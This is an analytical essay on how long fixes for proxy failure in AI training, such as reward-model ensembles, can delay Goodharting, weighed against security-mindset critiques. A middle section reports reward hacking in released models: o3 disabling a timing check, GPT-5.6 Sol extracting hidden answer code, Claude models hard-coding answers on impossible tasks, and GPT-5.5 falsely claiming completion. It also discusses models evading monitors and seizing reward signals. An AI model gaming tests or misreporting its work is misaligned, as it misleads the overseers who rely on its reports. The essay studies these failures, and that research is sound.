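Reinforcement learning compute is the kind most closely related to optimization pressure, because reinforcement learning is the stage in which developers push a model towards a high score, but it is still an indirect measure. Developers can use the compute for longer answers, larger models or new problems without pushing harder on the old ones, and much of the reward in programming and mathematics comes from automatic tests rather than a reward model.

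Task length measures what a finished system can do, which depends on its size, data and tools as well as on reinforcement learning, so it makes little sense to multiply a search budget by the growth in task length. Task length still matters because a more capable system may find flaws that a weaker one would miss, and people may find its work harder to check. For the ensemble, one to three years is a reasonable working range if developers keep increasing their search at roughly the pace of training compute. The range is based on that assumption, not on a measurement of optimization pressure.

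### A race between capability and better proxies

The conversion formula assumes that the proxy stays fixed while optimization pressure on it grows, but in practice developers also improve their proxies. One model therefore treats the problem as a race between AI capability and people's ability to teach AI systems human values.

The race model starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about features that a proxy omits. Suppose the proxy for a content recommendation system covers only advertising revenue and engagement quality, but people also care about content diversity and community well-being. According to the theorem, fully optimizing the proxy reduces diversity and well-being to their minimum.

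The theorem assumes that the system can vary each feature freely, within its resources. In the race model, this assumption fails because the things people value tend to go together in the situations that are easy to reach. A weak recommender may find no way to raise both revenue and engagement without keeping some diversity. It chooses actions rather than whole states of the world, and a single action affects many features. A system needs capability to separate the features the proxy omits from those it includes, and it needs more as the proxy includes more features.

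At each level of capability, optimizing a proxy roughly serves the true goal as long as the proxy's error stays below a certain limit. That limit shrinks as systems become more capable. The actual error also shrinks as methods for learning human values from feedback and behavior improve, so safety depends on which shrinks faster. Methods that limit a system's side effects may raise the amount of error that can be tolerated.

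The race model gives no rates, but the conversion formula extends to it if both sides change steadily. Suppose better data and better reward models raise the pressure a proxy can withstand h-fold every year. The pressure then gains on the proxy by a factor of only g/h a year, and a remedy that adds a single factor of F buys

log F / (log g − log h)

years. If pressure grows fivefold a year and the proxy's limit doubles, the ensemble buys 3.3 years instead of 1.9. If the limit grows fourfold, it buys almost 14 years. If the limit grows as fast as the pressure, a proxy that is sound today never fails. A delaying remedy is thus worth most when proxies are already improving almost fast enough without it.

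Nobody has measured h over several years of AI development. Consumer markets could give a rough idea of the tolerable error. A market for air conditioners, for example, works like an optimizer of fixed capability whose proxy combines profit, customer ratings and professional reviews. If the products it selects differ greatly from those that would serve buyers best, the tolerable error is small even for a fairly weak optimizer. How fast value learning improves depends partly on whether people can tell how well a system has done its task.

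Critics have replied with several objections, one of which is again that the original theorem allows no gain without a loss elsewhere. This objection weakens the pessimistic theorem but leaves the race model largely intact, because the race model already assumes that the theorem does not describe weak systems.

A more serious objection is that a system can do great harm without driving any feature to its minimum. Many possible worlds satisfy the proxy, but people want only some of them. A capable system will tend towards those that are easiest to reach and maintain. It may then take steps that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or resisting correction. Valued features usually go together, but this offers little protection against a system that secures its proxy score by preventing people from interfering.

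The same critic argues that value learning can fall behind in many ways but keep pace in only a few, so the optimists carry the burden of proof. Having more ways to fall behind doesn't make failure likely, because the outcome depends on research and spending and is not drawn at random. The point about the burden of proof is stronger, because a plan that relies on proxies improving fast enough needs evidence about how fast they improve and how fast optimization increases, and so far neither rate has been measured.

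The race model also leaves out other causes of failure. A system could learn a different goal from the one it was trained on, so even a perfect proxy might not make it safe. A proxy can also fail suddenly, rather than decline gradually as smooth curves suggest.

### When developers spend the slack

Both formulas assume that a remedy doesn't change how fast developers increase the pressure. That is plausible when compute limits them. But some developers stop training because an outside measure of quality has begun to fall. With a sturdier proxy, they can keep training to the new limit. The remedy then gives them a more capable model but no extra time.

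Developers may also use only part of the slack. If they immediately use a share s of it, measured on the logarithmic scale, the remedy delays failure by (1 − s) times the original number of years. At fivefold growth, a developer who immediately uses half of the ensemble's slack has about 11 months left.

Using all of the extra optimization is risky because the proxy's breaking point is uncertain. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate that point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. Under such a limit, optimization pressure would stop growing, and a proxy that could withstand that pressure would last indefinitely. People would still have to choose the limit without knowing the breaking point, but they could set it below levels that earlier tests had shown to be safe.

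Experiments on ensembles show how developers could use the slack. With a pessimistic ensemble, Coste and colleagues could use a much smaller KL penalty, which let the model move further from its starting point and give better answers. They counted this as a success, and it is one for a company that wants a better product. But a developer that uses the slack to improve its model can't also use it to gain time.

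There is little evidence that companies do this. The closest is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report that the model's developer, Anthropic, published on its tests. A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks in training may go on to misbehave elsewhere. To prevent this, Anthropic uses *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable there. It has done so since Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in many of its programming environments, including those most open to cheating.

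Inoculation prompting makes it less risky to keep training in flawed environments that a developer might otherwise have to repair or abandon. Continuing to train in them would be one way to use slack. But Anthropic doesn't report that it trained longer or harder because of the method, so the example shows only that a company could use a remedy this way.

Better evidence would come from comparing optimization pressure before and after a company adopts a remedy. If the pressure rose faster than usual just afterwards, the company probably used some of the slack to optimize harder. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because, as Epoch AI notes, most leading developers disclose little about how they train their reasoning models. For planning, it seems safer to count bought time only if the developer has committed to a limit on optimization or is clearly limited by compute.

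### Cheating in released models

Evaluations of released models give a rough record of how well fixes have held. Most of the evidence concerns programming tasks, on which a model can hack its reward by changing the tests, hard-coding the expected results or finding the answer key. These evaluations measure behavior after training, so they show whether models still exploit scores after companies have tried to stop them, but they don't locate the point of proxy divergence.

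METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases from OpenAI's o3. When METR asked for a fast program, o3 found the correct answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it and disabled part of the timing check. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies at least 30% of runs. The model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain much of the difference, though the tasks were also harder.

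METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, but it had not measured the trend. Each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates were probably higher than the ones it found. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. In four other test scenarios in 2025, o3 again cheated the most, and Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

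Anthropic's tests also show a large improvement after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic selected difficult programming tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to cheat. An automatic classifier flagged cheating in 44% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions, 9% of Claude Opus 4's and 4% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Hidden tests showed a smaller improvement, from 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 13% for Opus 4 and 12% for Sonnet 4.

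For the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic tested models on tasks it chose because several earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.1, had cheated on them. The cheating rate measured by the classifier was 14% for Opus 4.1, 6% for Haiku 4.5, 1% for Sonnet 4.5 and zero for Opus 4.5. Choosing tasks this way makes the earlier models look worse than they would on a fresh selection. The tasks also came from Anthropic's training distribution, so the low rates may mean that Anthropic removed familiar forms of cheating but not the tendency to cheat.

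Impossible tasks are a harder test, since a model can only admit failure or cheat. Anthropic gave its models such tasks both with minimal instructions and with a request not to hard-code answers and to report any problem. The results come from three rounds of testing:

| Model | Round of tests | Minimal instructions | Asked not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 card | 78% | 80% |
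| Claude Opus 4 | Claude 4 card | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 4 card | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 card | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 card | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 card | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 card | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 45% | 12.5% |

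The 2026 figures come from summaries of Anthropic's system cards. *Reward Hacking* gives the rates for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and the technology site All Things How gives the rates for Opus 4.7. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with 40 attempts. If so, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts.

Comparisons within a round are safer than comparisons between rounds. Opus 4.1's rate of 80%, compared with 51% for Opus 4, could mean that the newer model was worse or that Anthropic had made the test harder. Scoring errors can also reverse a comparison. Anthropic first reported that, when asked not to cheat, Opus 4 cheated on 5% of impossible tasks and Sonnet 4 on 10%, but later corrected these rates to 19% and 7%.

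According to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also updates the grading criteria for its broader behavioral tests with each generation, though it tests all the models in a round with the same criteria. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its measured rate of misbehavior will be lower than the rate users would see. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this is an overall judgement and can't be used to extend a series of cheating rates.

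The evidence on OpenAI's models is less encouraging. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, a year after its report on o3, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR gave no percentage and warned that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its system card.

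The cheating made it hard to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. An estimated growth rate for task length would therefore depend heavily on how researchers treated a few cheating attempts.

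*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. This can't be compared directly with the 45% for Claude Opus 4.7, which counts attempts to cheat. The paper also notes that such behavior seems to get worse on harder tasks. A fix that works today may therefore become less effective as people give AI systems more difficult work.

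Anthropic greatly reduced cheating on tasks it knew were vulnerable, and those gains lasted through several releases. On impossible tasks, cheating rates with minimal instructions fell after Claude 3.7 Sonnet but mostly stayed between 37% and 55% from Claude 4 onwards, with Opus 4.1 well above that range and Haiku 4.5 below it. If optimization pressure rose over that period, a steady rate could mean that fixes roughly offset it. But Anthropic changed its models, training and tests together, so the record doesn't show how long any single fix lasted. To find out, a company would have to train successive models with one fix left unchanged and give them all the same tests.

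Even a falling rate of cheating would need careful checking. In its 2025 report, METR warned that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. METR thinks repairing the scoring function whenever a monitor finds a flaw is more robust, though harder. In 2026, METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. It argues that ruling this out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

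## Whether a strong optimizer makes delay worthless

Converting extra optimization into calendar time assumes that a stronger optimizer does more of what weaker ones did. Critics of delay expect instead that a strong enough optimizer will reach a high score by some route that never appeared in tests on weaker systems, which would make the measured allowance a poor guide to how long a proxy will last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued this at length, mostly by comparing AI safety with computer security.

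### A gate in the desert

On Arbital's page about the AI safety mindset, Yudkowsky describes an engineer who writes a program that takes a dangerous action only when someone enters a random 20-character password. The computer is in a locked fortress, bodyguards protect the only person who knows the password, and the engineer has proved mathematically that the program can answer only "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer then explains how to extract the password by timing the answers. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker can use these delays to work out the first character, then the second, and so on.

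If a 20-character password uses only lower-case letters, someone guessing blindly faces about 2 × 10^28 possibilities. Someone timing the answers has to try at most 26 letters in each of 20 positions, or 520 guesses, each repeated often enough to average out random delays. Doubling the password's length squares the number of blind guesses but only doubles the number of timed ones. If attackers could make five times as many guesses each year as the year before, the longer password would delay blind guessing by 40 years and timing by five months.

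The cryptographer compares the fortress to a gate a hundred meters high in the middle of a desert, where doubling the gate's height would not stop people from walking around it.

An evaluator ensemble may be a gate of this kind. Its guaranteed search budget is measured in answers that a language model happens to produce, and adding judges increases it. But some systems might be able to take control of whatever carries the score. Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed to maximize a reward signal, would get more reward by seizing the signal from its programmers than by pleasing them. Adding judges would not make the ensemble any harder to fool for a system that can do this.

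### How selection finds rare flaws

Even an optimizer that does no strategic reasoning can use up a safety margin, because selection makes rare events common. In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant gives the example of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only about one draw in 30,000 exceeds 4, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly does.

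The same holds for flaws in a proxy. Suppose one answer in a million has a flaw that the proxy overrates so much that the answer always wins when it turns up. The chance that a search includes such an answer is 0.1% for a thousand answers, 63% for a million, and nearly 100% for ten million. It rises from 10% to 90% as the search budget grows 22-fold, which takes less than two years if the budget grows fivefold a year.

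Fixing that flaw delays failure until the search finds the next one. If the next flaw affects one answer in a hundred million, the fix multiplies the safe search budget by 100 and lasts 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth. But rarity protects a proxy only against a search that finds flaws by chance. A system that understands how the proxy works can look for flaws on purpose, as the cryptographer did, and may find one that is a hundred times rarer almost as quickly.

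Garrabrant's other example concerns small errors in the target. One rule picks, from a set of random numbers between 0 and 1, the number furthest from 0.499. A second rule picks the number furthest from 0.501. With ten numbers, the two rules behave almost identically, and each picks a number near 1 about half the time. With a thousand numbers, the first rule picks a number near 1 in 93% of cases, and the second does so in only 7%. With ten thousand, they almost always pick numbers at opposite ends of the range. Someone who compared the two targets only under weak optimization, with ten numbers, would think them interchangeable.

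Garrabrant concludes from this that strong optimization calls for a mathematician's precision even when people want only an approximate answer. He wants researchers to understand AI systems as deeply as engineers understand steam engines and rockets. He doesn't ask for certainty that a system is safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

### Designs that hold at any strength

If flaws can surface at any level of optimization, one response is to judge a design at the highest level imaginable. Under Arbital's *Omni Test*, designers consider what an AI system would do if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then harm people, they have built the wrong system, however weak it is today. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA's attitude to software. If a space probe's operating system would crash when seven planets lined up, NASA's engineers would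 fix it even though the planets will not line up during the mission, because a program that can crash at all has something wrong with it.

Every delaying remedy fails the Omni Test by definition, even one that is certain to keep a proxy working for a million years. The test only separates preventing remedies from all others, so it doesn't help a developer who has to choose among delaying ones.

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant proposes a similar check, asking what would happen if the system fully maximized whatever it is optimizing. He also considers whether a safety scheme depends on two parts of a system being about equally capable, such as one that suggests plans and another that looks for problems in them. If the suggester improves faster, it can find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. An ensemble of fixed reward models faces the same risk whenever the language model it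 scores keeps improving.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the phrase *True Name* for a mathematical definition that fits a concept so well that it holds under any amount of optimization. One example is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If an encrypted message has zero mutual information with the original text, no amount of computing will recover the text from it. A one-time pad achieves this by combining the text with a random key that is as long as the text and never reused. Arbital describes programmers who repeat a short key instead and get a cipher that an expert can break easily.

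A proxy built on the True Name of what people want would prevent failure instead of delaying it, but nobody has found one. Even a one-time pad protects only what its definition covers, and a thief can still steal the key.

### What the argument assumes

The security argument combines several premises that people often accept or reject together:

- Growth: optimization pressure will eventually pass any finite limit.
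- Speed: it may pass the limit faster than people can react.
- Irreversibility: nobody can undo the first serious failure.
- Concealment: a patch hides the flaw it covers.

They support different conclusions.

| Conclusion | Premise it requires |
|---|---|
| A delaying remedy will fail at some point | Growth |
| The bought time may be close to zero | Speed |
| People cannot repair the proxy after it fails and carry on | Irreversibility |
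| A remedy can leave people worse off than no remedy | Concealment |

Growth in optimization pressure doesn't by itself make a delay worthless. Suppose a proxy would fail in 2030 without a remedy and in 2032 with it. If a better method arrives in 2031, the remedy keeps the proxy working until it can be replaced. If the method arrives in 2029, nobody needs the remedy, and if it arrives in 2040, the remedy adds only two good years. Optimization pressure passes the limit in every case, so the value of the delay depends on when the replacement arrives. Growth is also less certain than the others suggest. Garrabrant thinks AI is very early on a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Such a curve would take systems far beyond today's limits but not beyond every limit.

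A sudden rise in pressure does more damage. A tenfold jump would use up three quarters, on a log scale, of the 21.5-fold allowance in the earlier ensemble example, leaving less than six months at fivefold annual growth. A 21.5-fold jump would leave no time. Deliberately searching for flaws has the same effect even if compute grows smoothly, because the allowance then no longer measures what protects the proxy.

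Irreversibility matters because patching works well where people can survive the failures. Yudkowsky accepts this in his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The security mindset tries to make a system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible, rather than only guarding against the attacks one can imagine. In the dialogue, an investor named Amber asks Coral, a security expert, about a company that wants to build drones to buy and sell goods. Coral is scathing about the company's plan to think about security later, but she says that if a program destroys nothing important when it fails, fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of limited resources.

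Coral lists conditions that would have made the drones tolerable. Each day they would carry only a small part of the company's cash, the company could repay every customer for a day's losses, and someone would check paper receipts daily to catch errors early. Amber replies that the company meets none of these conditions. A delaying remedy for an AI system is easier to defend when the possible loss is small and people would notice it quickly, as with a chatbot that recommends films. It is much harder to defend for a system that runs a power grid.

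### When a patch conceals a flaw

Delay would be harmful if the failure were concealed. Yudkowsky calls one form of concealment the *nearest unblocked strategy*. When designers forbid one way of getting a high score, the optimizer moves to the most similar way that is still allowed. For example, if developers penalized lists because a reward model overrates them, the language model might switch to numbered paragraphs, which the penalty doesn't cover.

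*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a 2019 post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point with a prison analogy. Prisoners work around the building, and the staff start watching office block 17 and punishing any plotting there. Prisoners who planned to dig a tunnel in block 17 dig it in block 18 instead. The staff get better work out of block 17, but the prison is no more secure. According to the post, anyone who patches a flaw in an AI system and then relaxes is assuming that no powerful optimizer will look for similar flaws.

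The danger in this case is that developers will relax. Arbital calls this the *valley of dangerous complacency*, in which a system works often enough for people to lower their guard, like a robotic car that nearly always steers perfectly but sometimes drives off a cliff. Developers can avoid much of the danger by keeping the cases on which the old proxy failed, continuing to test with an outside measure, and not giving the system more responsibility just because the known failures have stopped. Patches may also make a flaw harder to exploit even when they don't remove it, because each one leaves the system fewer ways to exploit it.

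Some patches conceal flaws directly. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized the post for his newsletter, added that developers who use transparency tools during training will select models whose bad reasoning the tools can't detect. METR warns of the same process when developers penalize the cheating that a monitor catches. A patch that trains against a detector therefore deserves more suspicion than one that improves the proxy and leaves the detector out of training.

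Added complexity can also do harm. According to Arbital, the makers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the machine look stronger, but it also meant that no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, which codebreakers exploited heavily.

### Small improvements to poor odds

Yudkowsky has another reason to think little of delaying remedies, one that doesn't depend on these premises. In the 2017 dialogue, Amber argues that raising the drone project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be well worth it. Coral answers that effort usually multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against a project are a million to one, good advice might multiply its chances by five, which leaves the odds against it at 200,000 to one.

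The effect of the same multiplication depends heavily on the starting odds. Making the odds five times better raises a 15% chance of success to 47%, and a 50% chance to 83%. A remedy can therefore look worthless to someone who thinks the whole enterprise is almost hopeless and very valuable to someone who gives it even chances, although both agree about what the remedy does. Some of the dispute over delay is probably about these starting odds.

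Coral also insists that nobody can add robustness to a finished system. Every part an attacker can reach, and everything those parts interact with, has to be robust from the start. She estimates that a secure version of a novel project takes at least two years or 50% longer than a careless one, whichever is less, and she calls even this very optimistic.

This argument is a reason not to expect a patched proxy to grow into a safe one. It is also a reason to want delay, because the secure project needs extra years. At fivefold growth, the ensemble would delay failure by about the two years in Coral's figure. That figure is for software and can't be applied precisely to alignment, but it shows that someone with the security mindset can still value delay, provided that a separate effort uses the time to build something sounder.

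### Avoiding the adversary

In the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Shah accepts that people need security against a powerful adversarial optimizer, but objects that they can choose not to build one. He prefers to make AI systems that try to do what people want, so that they never become adversaries. If that fails, developers could keep the systems from becoming too powerful or not build them at all. He thinks trying to secure an adversarial system much more powerful than its makers should be the last resort.

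Shah still sees a need for some security-like thinking. If developers rely on a detector to stop adversarial behavior before it develops, the detector has to be very reliable, because an accidental failure could produce an adversary that resists correction. But no adversary is working against the detector at that stage, so developers only need a very low rate of accidental failure, which is easier to achieve than safety against someone trying to evade the detector.

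He also hopes to learn from smaller failures. AI systems will do things nobody had imagined, and if some of these cause real but limited damage, people will start to imagine them. He doubts that capable AI will ruthlessly pursue one simple goal, because long before such a system reached human-level intelligence, it would violate common sense too often to be useful. He expects systems to be uncertain about their goals, which makes extreme actions unattractive because an extreme state of the world tends to be good for only a few goals. Some constraints are also easy to learn, such as that people don't want to die.

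Shah says that all of this depends on gradual progress. If he were convinced that AI capabilities would jump, he expects he would change his views radically and be much less optimistic. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he considers a slow rise in capabilities much more likely than a fast one, and he is more confident than MIRI that researchers will fix problems as they come up. Studies of how researchers handled past problems could change his mind on this last point.

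The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Arbital also expects anyone who tries to outwit a superhuman adversary to lose, and advises never facing one. Both that page and Shah's comments treat an AI that doesn't want to harm anyone as the first line of defense. The two sides disagree about how easy it is to avoid creating an adversary by accident. A participant in the discussion who defended Yudkowsky's view compared the task to balancing on a knife's edge, because slightly too much optimization brings disaster and too little makes the system useless.

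Remedies that delay failure fit Shah's plan fairly well. A sturdier proxy widens the range of optimization within which a system is both useful and safe, so it is easier to stay within that range. Garrabrant similarly allows, at the end of *Robustness to Scale*, that people may have to depend on systems that aren't very robust and take care not to push them too far, but he asks that they at least realize they are doing so.

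### Whether training is an adversary

Quintin Pope disputes the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that most fields, including childrearing, do without a security mindset. He considers childrearing an important parallel to training an AI system. A bank's computers need security because intelligent people try to break into them, whereas the laws that govern how training changes a model aren't intelligent and don't try to defeat anyone.

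Pope grants that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and that the security mindset would be appropriate once one existed. But he thinks research should concentrate on how to train systems that don't exploit their specifications, and that it has already made enormous progress on this. Much of that progress comes from pretraining, which gives a model sensible expectations about what a limited set of examples is meant to teach. He cites a study in which the language model RoBERTa, given enough pretraining, came to prefer general linguistic rules to shortcuts that fit the same examples.

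One commenter agreed that training is neutral but gave this less weight than Pope did. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and that program may be an adversary even though the search wasn't. If only a few combinations of score and training data lead to an AI that shares people's goals, developers need the security mindset when choosing one.

Pope's objection also doesn't refute Garrabrant's argument, which applies to any optimization and requires no adversary. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy failed even though nothing was trying to deceive it, so Pope's objection can't show that a proxy will hold.

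Delay is more credible if the pressure on a proxy comes from a blind search, because flaws then tend to appear roughly in order of how easily the search finds them. Researchers can measure where a proxy fails, fit a curve and make a reasonable forecast. An adversary would make that forecast useless by going directly to the worst flaw. How far researchers can trust the measured allowance therefore depends on whether the trained system has begun to look for flaws deliberately.

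In programming, some systems already do something like this. o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol dug out hidden answers in METR's tests, rather than stumbling on a rare flaw after millions of random tries. Neither case shows a system plotting against its developers, and both involve tasks with an unusually exposed score. But they make it unsafe to apply an allowance from best-of-n experiments to models like these.

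A commenter on Arbital's page considers it sensible to assume that a system built to maximize something might do so very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive result of training may be a malicious superintelligence. The first assumption is enough to show that proxies fail under optimization pressure, but it would take something closer to the second to make every measured allowance meaningless.

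### Assuming gradual progress

Shah's reply depends on gradual progress, and defenders of the security mindset object to relying on that. In the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a participant summarized Yudkowsky as holding that nobody should accept "I'm sure capabilities won't jump" as a step in showing that an AI is safe, just as a security expert would never accept "I'm sure nothing like that will happen" as a step in showing that a system is secure. On this view, a plan should work even if capabilities do jump.

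Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky also expects jumps, but cares more about how capable AI becomes and how fast than about whether the rise is smooth. In an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from nothing and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in less than a day. He said that even a year would be very little time, but that the scenario he fears would not happen if general AI took 20 years to gain its power. His case against relying on delay therefore depends on speed as much as Shah's case for learning from failures does.

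Shah agreed that a plan that survives a jump would be better, other things being equal, but he thought it would take much more time and effort, and that whether people have that time is an empirical question. This answer has some force, because a rule against assuming anything favorable works well when a system's designer can postpone the launch, but is less helpful when every available plan relies on something favorable and doing nothing is risky too. As a commenter on Arbital's page observes, recommending the security mindset usually implies a claim about how the burden of extra work compares with the harm from attacks.

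Uncertainty about a jump reduces the value of a delay but doesn't eliminate it. If there is a 40% chance of a jump that makes a remedy useless, and the remedy otherwise does what the measurements predict, its expected value is 60% of what it would be under gradual progress. A critic who claims the remedy is worthless has to be certain of the jump or show that the remedy does harm in the meantime.

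The rejoinder does rule out relying on gradual progress without saying so. Arbital advises people who defend a plan by saying "that's fine because of Y" to mark Y as a *load-bearing premise*, meaning that the plan fails if Y is false. Gradual progress is such a premise for nearly every delaying remedy. The fairly steady growth of training compute over many years supports it, but the jump in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 shows that the compute closest to the proxy can grow much faster than the total.

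### Safes, alarms and guards

Security experts accept protection that only delays an attacker, although the appeal to computer security suggests otherwise. Makers of safes openly sell delay, and everyone involved knows that a burglar with enough time will get in. In the United States, a safe rated TL-15 has resisted 15 minutes of attack with specified tools, and one rated TL-30 has resisted 30. The testers count only the minutes they spend working on the safe.

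Such a safe works because an alarm summons guards. It protects its contents if

resistance time > time to raise the alarm + time for guards to arrive.

A safe that takes 30 minutes to break open is more than adequate if an alarm sounds within a minute and guards are ten minutes away. Without an alarm, a burglar who breaks in on Friday evening may have 60 hours, so a safe that takes an hour to break open would be no better.

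Computer security works similarly. Arbital explains that, with tremendous effort, defenders can make someone's files so hard to read over the internet that a major government has to send a person to break into the apartment. The RSA cipher relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but nobody has proved that this is hard for ordinary computers, and a large quantum computer could do it quickly. Cryptographers use such ciphers anyway and plan to replace them before they are broken, using a rule of thumb called Mosca's inequality.

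A remedy that delays a proxy's failure is like a safe in several ways. It needs a rating that states the kind and amount of attack it can withstand, just as a safe's rating names the tools. Its value depends on what happens during the delay. A developer can waste a sturdier proxy by optimizing harder, as an owner can waste a better safe by keeping more cash in it.

The comparison with safes fails in other ways. Burglars' tools change slowly, and testers can use the same ones, but nobody can test a proxy against an optimizer that doesn't exist yet. Arbital expresses doubt that any security would stop an adversary as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. A safe under attack can set off an alarm, but a failing proxy may keep giving excellent scores, so someone has to build a separate alarm from outside measures or other warning signs. The owner of a safe can also insure its contents.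 Arbital recommends answering a request for an operating system that will stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world depending on it, with "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

The largest difference between a safe and an AI proxy is that the guards who protect the safe already exist. A shopkeeper who buys a 30-minute safe knows roughly how long the guards take to arrive and that they can deal with a burglar. For an AI proxy, the guards are better alignment methods, which nobody has yet developed. Many people hope that AI systems will help develop them, but critics object that any system able to do so would already be dangerous.

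## How soon better alignment methods could arrive

Bought time has to last until a better alignment method is in use, which takes longer than inventing one. Researchers must find the method, check that it works on stronger systems than those they developed it on, and build it into the training of new models. If the method changes pretraining, it can't help a model that is already pretrained, so developers can only use it on the next one. If discovery takes a year, and checking and adoption take six months each, then delaying the proxy's failure by 18 months isn't enough, even though researchers would have found the method six months before the failure.

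Nobody can schedule the discovery of better alignment methods, but AI systems might make it happen sooner. Researchers have argued for years about how much sooner, and in 2026 some began to measure the effect.

### A minimal viable product

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that people don't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, which may be beyond them. He proposed a smaller goal, an alignment *minimal viable product*. This would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems, which could then help align their successors.

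Leike thought that such a system wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once. It also wouldn't have to be fully aligned. It could do useful research without internet access and without telling people everything it knew, as long as some of what it told them helped. People wouldn't need to come up with fundamentally new ideas themselves, provided they could recognize a good proposal, perhaps with AI assistance.

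At the time, Leike thought the main obstacle was a shortage of people. Alignment had more promising projects than researchers to carry them out, and automation would let money and computing power make up for the missing researchers. He wondered how good the best of 100 machine-written alignment ideas would be, or the best of a million. Picking the best idea would be best-of-n sampling with a reviewer's judgement as the proxy, so the chosen idea would need careful checking.

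Leike also saw a serious drawback. Much of the daily work in alignment research is the same as in other machine learning research, so a system that speeds up one will probably speed up the other. He expected AI companies to automate their research anyway, so an alignment product wouldn't change the overall pace. But faster research of both kinds affects how long a proxy lasts. In the earlier example, optimization pressure grew fivefold a year, the pressure that the proxy could withstand doubled each year, and the ensemble bought 3.3 years. If AI assistance turned that doubling into a tripling, the ensemble would buy six years. If it also made optimization pressure grow tenfold a year, the ensemble would buy only 2.5 years.

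### The sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the same race in 2025 as two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, they help people make AI safe, which lets people safely use more capable helpers. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or hold it back.

Carlsmith's *sweet spot* is the range of capability in which this would be easiest. AI systems in that range can radically improve alignment research, risk assessment or people's ability to restrain AI development, but they can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

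A month of delay in the sweet spot is worth more than an earlier month because AI systems can do so much of the work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they make alignment research five times as fast. The earlier ensemble gained about 23 months. If all of them come before the sweet spot, researchers get 23 months of ordinary work. If 12 come before it and 11 within it, they get the equivalent of 67 months. Delay beyond the sweet spot is more dangerous because the systems could then overpower people, and safety would depend on their choosing not to.

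Better computer security and monitoring for rogue AI systems can widen the range by keeping more capable systems from taking over, and AI could help provide both. The range may also differ between tasks. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help governments and companies coordinate before it can help much with alignment research.

He isn't sure that people will benefit from a sweet spot. Systems capable enough to help might already be able to overpower people. The range might exist but be so narrow that developers pass through it very quickly. Or developers might stay in it for a while but fail to get good safety work out of their systems, not notice they are in it, or use the systems for other things. He also worries that AI will learn to speed up AI development long before it learns to do alignment research.

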